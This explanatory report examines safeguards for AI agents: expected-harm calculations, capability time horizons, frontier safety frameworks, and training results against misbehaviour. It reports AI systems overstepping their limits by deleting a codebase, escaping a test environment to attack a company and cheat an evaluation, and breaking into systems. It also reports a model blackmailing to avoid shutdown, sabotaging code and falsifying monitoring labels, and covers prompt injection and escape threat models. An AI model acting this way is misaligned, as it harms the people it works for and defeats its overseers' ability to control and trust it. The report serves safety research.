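# How much protection AI agents will need, and how well current safety methods work

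## What is uncertain about safeguards for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The model is usually a large language model, which on its own only turns text into more text. Developers wrap it in software called scaffolding, which passes the model's output to a web browser, file system, payment service or another agent and returns the result so the model can produce the next step. This loop may run for minutes or days. Someone can ask for a piece of software in the morning, leave, and return in the evening to find that the agent has written it, tested it and installed it on a live server.

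A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, catch or limit harm from an AI system. Developers already use many safeguards for agents, but nobody can yet say with much confidence how strong a given agent's safeguards need to be, or how much protection the existing ones provide.

### From answering to acting

A person decides whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can act without that check. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says agents carry heightened risk because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does damage (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of scientists, developers and officials, makes the same distinction and cites a July 2025 case in which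 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a milder, hypothetical example. A user outside Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If the assistant had only suggested the ticket in a chat window, the mistake would have cost the user nothing.

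Longer tasks also add risk, because an agent that misreads its instructions at the third step may base the next forty steps on that mistake. When several agents share a job, one agent's error can spread to the rest. Agents also take in material that neither the user nor the developer wrote, and text on a web page can make an agent act against its user's intentions, an attack called prompt injection. Safety results for a chatbot may not hold for an agent built on the same model. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models used as chatbots.

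There is no sharp boundary between chatbots and agents. Shavit and colleagues treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with four components: how complex the goal is, how complex the environment is, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how much it can do without supervision. A system can increase on any one of these without the others changing much. So it is not obvious when a developer should stop relying on protections that suited a chatbot and design new ones.

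### The main kinds of safeguard

Alignment training is meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, typically by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. It shapes the model's tendencies before deployment. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block material that looks dangerous.

Permissions and isolation limit what an agent can reach. An agent without access to a company's bank account cannot empty it, and an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from live systems, can make mistakes without affecting those systems. Monitoring means watching the agent while it works. It may cover the agent's actions, the model's internal computations or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before they act. Another AI model usually does much of the monitoring, since no human could read all of this material.

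Human approval requires the agent to wait for a person to confirm a plan or a risky step. Incident response means shutting the agent down after something goes wrong, undoing the damage where possible, and telling others who run similar systems.

Different people are responsible for these measures. In the cheesecake case, the model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to delegate spending, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Developers now commonly combine several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Its benefit depends on whether the safeguards miss the same actions. Two safeguards that each miss one in ten harmful actions will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still one in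 ten if they miss the same ones.

### How much is needed, and how much there is

Discussions of agent safety often conflate how effective a safeguard is with how much protection is needed. Effectiveness is how much a safeguard lowers the chance or size of harm under stated conditions. Need is how far the risk has to fall before it is tolerable. Safeguards are adequate if the residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place, is at or below the level judged tolerable. Whether a safeguard is adequate therefore depends on what the agent does and where, as well as on how strong the safeguard is.

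A simple formula keeps the pieces apart:

*expected harm = number of agent actions × chance that an action would be harmful × miss rate × harm per event*

The second term is the share of actions that would do harm if nothing stopped them. The miss rate is the share of these actions that the safeguards fail to stop. Harm per event is the average damage from each action that gets through.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents attempt a million actions a day, that one in 100,000 would be harmful, and that each harmful action would cause $5,000 of damage on average. Without safeguards, the ten harmful actions a day would cause an expected $50,000 of damage. Safeguards that miss 10% of them would reduce that to $5,000. If the company is willing to tolerate only $500 a day, its safeguards can miss at most 1%.

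If the share of actions that would be harmful were a hundred times lower, at one in ten million, the expected harm without any safeguards would already be only $500 a day, and the company would not need them. Whether the safeguards are adequate therefore depends on a rate that hardly anyone has measured well, even when their effectiveness stays the same.

How well do people know the four terms?

- The number of actions is the best known, at least to whoever runs the agents. Outsiders often cannot see it, and they see least of all where AI companies use agents internally.
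- The chance that an action would be harmful is poorly known. It depends on the model's propensities (what it tends to do, as against what it is able to do), on what users ask for and on how often attackers interfere. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe the science of evaluating propensities as not fully mature, and they note that some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.
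- The miss rate is hard to measure in real use, for an awkward reason. To calculate it, someone has to know about the harmful actions that the safeguards missed, and those are the ones most likely to have left no record. Tests get around this by planting harmful actions on purpose, but then the result holds for planted actions.
- Harm per event varies enormously with the setting. In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues single out three features of a deployment that bear on the gravest outcomes: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the agent can reach, and what it has authority to do. An agent that tidies spreadsheets and one that helps to run an energy grid may contain the same model.

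The tolerable level is a fifth unknown. Measurement alone will not determine it, because it is partly a judgement about who should bear which risks.

The formula also gives only an average, so it treats a certain loss of $5,000 as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion, though few people would find the two equally acceptable. Many agents run on the same few models, so they may fail at the same time, which would make the worst day far worse without changing the average. For grave harms, it makes more sense to set a limit on the chance of the event itself. Even then, the middle terms of the formula matter most and remain the hardest to estimate.

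### What the reviews of the field report

In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". They attribute this partly to how quickly developers change and release models, which makes it hard for researchers to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. Attackers also keep changing their methods, and the field has few shared metrics for comparing how safeguards perform over time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also report significant disagreement about whether current approaches are sufficient.

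In that update, Bengio and colleagues found no clearer answer to how much protection is needed. At least 12 companies had by then published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the capabilities a developer's models reach. The frameworks lacked clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk, linking capabilities to that level, or choosing the measures that would follow. Readers often had to infer the threshold from what the company said it would do, such as restricting access or delaying a release. Aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, use explicit numerical limits.

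The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues (February 2026), has a table of 17 technical safeguards in three groups: methods for developing safer models, methods for monitoring and control, and tools for tracing models and their outputs once they are in circulation. Each entry gives a short description, a merit and a limitation. It describes the merits in words, for example that content filters are "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse. No entry gives a rate that could go into the formula above, presumably because the underlying studies measured different things under different conditions. The table below matches each of the six kinds of safeguard described earlier with the term in the formula that it mainly changes and a limitation from the February report.

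| Safeguard | Term it mainly changes | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Chance that an action would be harmful | Training too hard for human approval can make models deceptive or flattering |
| Filters | Miss rate | Some attacks defeat them; they need extra computing power |
| Permissions and isolation | Chance that an action would be harmful; harm per event | They stop the agent from doing some useful tasks |
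| Monitoring | Miss rate | Written reasoning can be an unreliable guide, and training it to look harmless can teach a model to mislead |
| Human approval | Miss rate | People trust automated systems too readily and decide too slowly |
| Incident response | Harm per event | Little concrete evidence of how well it works for AI |

Much of the third column concerns trade-offs and human limits, which a better algorithm would not remove. An agent that asks permission for everything can do little on its own, and a person who must approve hundreds of steps a day will probably stop reading them. The February report concludes overall that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require, and that it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

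In the Singapore Consensus, dated July 2026, Bengio and colleagues conclude that testers cannot yet show that a system lacks a particular harmful capability, or that it will never behave in a particular harmful way. Evaluations tend to underestimate the worst a system can do, because it may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. They judge that established methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about that worst case.

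A companion report in the same volume sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Three concern design: least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), a traceable identity, and records that auditors can check. Three concern testing: validating an agent before deployment, hardening it against attack, and making sure that groups of agents stay stable. The other four apply while the agent runs: continuous checks on its behaviour, interruptibility, legibility (activity that people can follow) and human oversight. Some of these principles have mature evidence and usable tools behind them, while those that concern groups of interacting agents and the supply chains behind agents are still research topics.

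Several of these ideas are older than today's agents. In 2023, when OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4 and could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: checking that an agent suits its task, limiting its actions and requiring approval, setting sensible default behaviour, keeping its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable to someone, and keeping it interruptible. They also listed open questions about each practice, which they said the field would have to address before anyone could codify it. The 2026 list includes legibility and interruptibility by name, and attributability as traceable identity. This suggests that the field has known for some time what kinds of safeguards to use, but has been slower to learn how much each one achieves.

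However, Bengio and colleagues also judge in the Singapore Consensus that established methods such as fine-tuning, adversarial testing and monitoring would likely have prevented some recent AI incidents. If so, part of the shortfall comes from developers and deployers not using those methods, and better science would not fix that part. This also makes the miss rate harder to interpret, because in practice it depends on both how well a safeguard works and whether anyone turned it on.

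### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Governments and companies have to make decisions about agents despite this uncertainty. In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma: capabilities change faster than evidence about risks and remedies accumulates. Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is hard to resolve partly because developers cannot reliably predict or explain what their models do. Companies also hold much of the relevant information and do not have to share it, and competition rewards them for releasing quickly.

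Agents complicate this dilemma because the most informative evidence about safeguards comes from agents doing real work, so someone must let them do that work before the evidence can be collected. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, suggests that transparency and early risk assessment could help, using structured methods from fields such as nuclear safety and aircraft flight control to analyze possible accidents before they happen. It notes that similar methods mattered in the debates over smoking and the ozone layer. These methods can improve decisions made under uncertainty, but they do not supply the missing rates.

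The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues is already out of date because AI agents are improving so quickly. Its evidence stops in December 2025. It reported that the best agents then succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours. The length of task that agents could manage was doubling about every seven months, a rate that would bring it to more than six hours within a year. The report also listed multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed AI could not carry out independently. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, could cite agents that earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Even at the seven-month rate, if a study of safeguards takes a year to design, run and publish, agents will be able to handle tasks more than three times as long by the time it appears.

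The change weakens one of the February report's reasons for concluding that AI systems posed no immediate risk of escaping human control, namely that agents could not sustain long autonomous work. Other reasons remain, including the gap between isolated laboratory demonstrations and the robust combination of abilities that escape would require. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus still described current capabilities as insufficient for escape. But a safety argument that relies on what agents cannot do needs rechecking with each new generation of models.

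## Why is it hard to say how extensive the safeguards must be?

The protection an agent needs depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, what it can access, how many agents are running, and how much risk society will accept. Companies have only rough estimates of most of these quantities, and the errors compound because the quantities multiply together.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and that in one task out of 100,000 an agent attempts something seriously harmful. That makes 100 harmful attempts a day, or 36,500 a year. Safeguards that miss 10% of attempts would let ten through every day. If society will tolerate only one missed attempt a year, the safeguards can miss no more than one in 36,500, or about 0.003%.

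This is the expected-harm formula run backwards, from the tolerable result to the miss rate that would produce it:

*highest acceptable miss rate = harmful events tolerated per year ÷ harmful attempts per year*

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time by a factor of ten. The last row covers the case where society limits the year's total damage instead of the number of events.

| Input | In the example (1 in 36,500) | Tightens the limit to 1 in 365,000 | Loosens the limit to 1 in 3,650 |
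|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 10 million | 100 million | 1 million |
| Tasks with a harmful attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Events tolerated | One a year | One a decade | Ten a year |
| Damage per event | As estimated | Ten times the estimate | A tenth of the estimate |

Suppose all four inputs could be off by a factor of ten. If every error is favourable, safeguards that stop about three-quarters of harmful attempts are good enough. If every error is unfavourable, they can miss only one attempt in 365 million. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, but the requirement is very uncertain even if they don't. If each input is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, and the errors are independent, the estimated requirement will be wrong by a factor of at least 100 in five cases out of eight.

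The example is also lenient because it allows an average of one event a year, which still leaves a 63% chance of at least one in any given year, assuming events occur independently. If an event were so grave that society wanted no more than a 1% chance of it per year, the miss rate would have to be about one in 3.6 million.

A company could reach the milder target of one in 36,500 with five safeguards that each miss one attempt in ten, if their failures were entirely unrelated. That is a strong assumption because safeguards often rely on similar AI models, and testers would need a great many trials to confirm it.

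### Capability

An agent's capability affects which harms it could cause and how bad they could be. The best-known measure of agents' capability is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself may take much less time.

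Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR has each model attempt every task about eight times and has people do the same tasks to see how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)*

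where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months given in the February review by Bengio and colleagues. At the newer rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with little more than threefold at the older rate.

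The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the rate of progress METR estimates, though, horizons grow by that factor in little more than four months.

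There is little data on the longest tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why that forecast seemed much too conservative less than two months later: METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so the comparison may not mean much.

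It is also unclear how much improvement a tenfold increase in time horizon represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

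A larger dispute is over how well METR's chart predicts agents' performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of the chart with OpenAI and Google data on how agents perform inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. If Naam is right, METR's measure greatly overstates how much messy work a company can hand to an agent.

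That would be only partly reassuring. A business needs an agent that succeeds most of the time, whereas someone using an agent to cause harm may need it to succeed only once. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 27 hours and its 80% horizon is a quarter of that. The same curve would then give it a one-in-ten chance on tasks of about 240 hours, or six working weeks. In 20 independent attempts, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation extends the curve well beyond the tasks METR has used, and harmful tasks may differ from software benchmarks in other ways. But it shows why a horizon chosen to describe useful work is a poor guide to the worst an agent could do.

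### Propensity

Harmful attempts can come from users, attackers or the model itself, and the three rates vary independently. A bank's internal agent may never have a malicious user but still read hundreds of emails a day from strangers. Each deployment would therefore need its own estimate of the rate, which was one in 100,000 in the worked example, and a new version of the model could make that estimate obsolete.

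Agents that could cause very grave harm are difficult to test both safely and reliably. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, a position paper from IBM Research, Osogami (2025) points out that testing such an agent in the real world could itself cause irreversible damage. A test environment avoids that danger, but the agent may recognise it and behave well only while it is there. An agent could also behave as intended nearly all the time and misbehave only when its supervisors are not paying attention, in which case even a long clean record would be weak evidence that it is safe.

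The harm a model's propensities can cause also depends on its capabilities. A model that tends to cheat on tests is a nuisance if all it can do is write down a false answer. But *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. A tendency that developers could accept in a weak model may be unacceptable in a strong one, even if it appears no more often.

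### Access

Regulators have tended to judge a model's danger by how much computation its training took. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami argues that this threshold misses a distinctive feature of agents, which is that much of their ability comes from computation they do while working. Measuring that computation instead would not help much, because one agent can store its results for another to use, several copies can work on the same problem in parallel, and training and use are hard to separate in an agent that keeps learning.

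Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to T−1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of T. They would not allow sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions until there was such evidence for slightly shorter sequences. One practical advantage is that an operator can log an agent's actions, whereas nobody can observe the whole state of the open-ended environment those actions affect.

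The argument assumes that developers can spot and exclude any action that would be harmful by itself. That is doubtful, since deleting a company's codebase can take one command. Conversely, an agent could make 10,000 edits to a private draft and harm no one. A rule that counts steps is more useful if it also covers what those steps can affect.

Some of the agents with the broadest access work inside the companies that build them. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI warned about how laboratories use their own models. According to Gioino, Chan said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan said this may have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name any. He added that the evaluations companies publish before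 a release may not reflect where the model has actually been used.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models lacked the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during testing. There can be a good reason to switch safeguards off in a test, because testers cannot measure how well a model could carry out dangerous requests if it refuses them. But a safeguard that is off catches nothing, so the company must rely entirely on isolation and the other remaining measures while testing its newest models, whose capabilities it understands least.

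### The number of agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that total use is rising quickly. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ratio in its title counts running time, not useful output. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of productivity, but running time is more relevant to safeguards than useful output is, because an agent can do damage even while producing nothing of value.

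If nothing else changes, ten times as many agents will make about ten times as many harmful attempts. For a single disastrous event, the risk is the chance that at least one agent causes it. Osogami describes several parties running the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing of one another. The more times the agent is run, the more likely it is to find a loophole and violate an important constraint at least once. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, independently of the others, 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Each operator, looking only at its own few runs, might reasonably conclude that the risk was small.

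### Acceptable risk and "if-then" commitments

Developers have mostly dealt with acceptable risk through conditional promises in their frontier safety frameworks. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company promises to have certain protections in place before it goes further. This lets the company put off costly safeguards until a model warrants them, and gives outsiders a commitment they can hold it to.

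*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this logic should work. The company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then models how a capability could lead to that harm. From the model it derives pairs of thresholds, each made up of a measurable sign that risk has risen and a measurable standard that the safeguards must then meet. The thresholds include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. If the company cannot meet the standard, it pauses development or deployment. In the worked example, the "then" half of the promise would include a maximum miss rate, and the company would need to state the most risk it will accept before it could calculate that rate.

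Most companies have skipped that first step or left it vague. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each company and criterion, one researcher gave a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and two others reviewed it. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

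| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score among the 12 companies was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall could be closed without new science. The best existing practice is weakest in risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that covers acceptable risk, where the same company would have scored only 39%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

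These scores have limitations, though none changes the fact that the numbers are missing. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the documents promise, not what the companies do or how well their safeguards work, so a company could score well on thresholds that it set far too high. They also graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework.

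If a company hasn't stated how much risk it will tolerate, it can also change its thresholds and no one can tell whether the new ones are less safe. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. By then, its model Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company could use another's lower standards to justify lowering its own.

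Companies also often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they have to decide what to do in the meantime. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. Cohere, by contrast, left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework because it considered research on their likelihood still immature. Anthropic's approach seems to me safer for severe harms, but deciding to add protections as a precaution does not establish how strong they should be.

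The "then" side is weakest for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that for this risk companies typically describe open research directions instead of safeguards. Yet lawmakers are starting to build on these frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover internal use. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for violating them, but vague commitments are hard to violate, and it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

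### How difficult is the problem?

These gaps stem from a disagreement about what future agents will be like. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a range of possibilities without settling on one. In the optimistic case, existing methods such as training on human feedback are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic planned for the whole range because signs of the pessimistic case might be sudden and hard to spot. A good record with today's agents would therefore be consistent with both the optimistic case and, until quite late, the pessimistic one.

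Yoshua Bengio, who led the reviews discussed earlier, thinks that highly capable agents call for a different approach. A 2024 article he co-wrote with Michael Cohen and others argues, as Osogami reports, that developers should never build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Keeping control of its situation would usually help such an agent achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, so it would have a reason to deceive people and resist correction. Because of the testing dilemma, no one could safely establish that it would not do so. Bengio has since proposed developing "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and which could also check the actions of agents. In the formula, using a system without goals lowers the chance of a harmful attempt, so safety depends less on the miss rate.

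A ban on the most capable agents would go against the industry's current direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly in the hope that it will help with alignment. A ban would also have to define which agents it covers, and Osogami notes that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues offer is training computation, which has the weaknesses already described.

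Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put much less weight on the model itself. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet. The 2026 paper also expects highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, some people will run them without good safeguards, and developers' miss rates won't account for those cases. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat alignment as one defence among several and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected, to become central.

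They also doubt that benchmark results carry over to open-ended work. In their own first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers written by leading agents. That is evidence against expecting fully automated AI research right away. It is weaker evidence about how much harm an agent can do, because breaking into a server has a checkable result, and agents have improved fastest at tasks like that.

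Resilience reduces how strong the safeguards have to be. If backups and practised recovery cut the damage from each event to a tenth, the acceptable miss rate in the worked example rises from one in 36,500 to one in 3,650. Hospitals, banks and power companies can do much of this preparation without knowing anything about a model's propensities. But resilience doesn't help with irreversible harms, such as a deadly engineered pathogen or a permanent loss of control, so society would still have to rely on preventing the first event.

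## How well do current safety methods work when they are tested?

In published tests, safeguards for AI agents have prevented between a third and nearly all failures. Much of this range comes from studies defining failure differently, so a percentage means little unless you know how the study ran its test.

### Training the model

In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some of them, including its own Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company then tried to train this behaviour away. They measured progress with honeypots, test scenarios that give an agent a strong goal and an unethical shortcut to it. The shortcut was blackmail in one scenario, sabotaging research in another and framing someone for a crime in a third.

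Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. When acting as an agent, the model seems to have fallen back on its initial training on vast amounts of text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

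The team trained Sonnet 4 further on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the three honeypot tests. This lowered the model's average misbehaviour rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%.

A very different and much smaller dataset did at least as well. It consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The assistant never has to use a tool or resist a temptation itself. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

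| What the model trained on | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Passing up similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Although the last two rows of the table look equal, the model trained on advice did best on a broader automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Practising on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour beyond the honeypots. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 practised on honeypots and hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Practising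 on a test can therefore leave a developer worse informed than before, because the model stops failing the test but keeps the underlying tendency to misbehave.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, without demonstrating any responses to users. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed a character handling a difficult conversation calmly. In a model that had otherwise received only basic chat training, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the team added descriptions of tools to its safety exercises. The tools were useless for the task, but the model's behaviour on the honeypots improved faster, presumably because the exercises looked a little more like an agent's work.

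The team tested whether these gains would survive the rest of a model's training by putting a smaller model through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards for good results. The gains persisted, but this was an easy test because the exercises rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward the model for finishing coding tasks by whatever means worked. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that encourage cheating. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. That result is encouraging, although the company changed other parts of its training at the same time.

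Seven months later, a less optimistic colleague at the same company wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and it comes from a team whose own work, the study of models' internal computations, matters more if training falls short. But case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 also support it. In them, leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

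The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training has effects well beyond its own examples, but that the most natural kind does not. Developers have no way to tell in advance which kind they have. The 1% in the table also can't be used as the chance of a harmful action in the expected-harm formula, because the researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the model and most real tasks don't.

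### Automated searches for better training

AI agents can now look for ways to fix a safety failure themselves if there is a good test for it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an agent to reduce political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the idea to ten failures, including deception, power seeking, leaks of private information and prompt injection.

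For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could then see what the others had tried and make another proposal. The agents had to improve several benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) at once, without seeing the test cases, and one further benchmark stayed hidden from them altogether. The score for each benchmark was

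*share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)*

According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. If a model started at 60% on an honesty test, closing 85% of the gap to a perfect score would raise it to 94%, and closing 20% would raise it only to 68%.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the failures in audits where another AI model invented new situations in multi-turn conversations. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over. This matches what Kutasov and colleagues found with honeypots.

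The comparison with people is less clear-cut than it looks. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also inflates the result somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and read the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Agents can produce so many partly because they cost about $4 an hour, while the human participants were paid $150 an hour.

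The improved models also scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The check could only detect losses of more than about 11 to 13 points, so none of these drops disqualified a method. It ruled out a collapse in ability, but a company selling the model would probably notice a ten-point loss.

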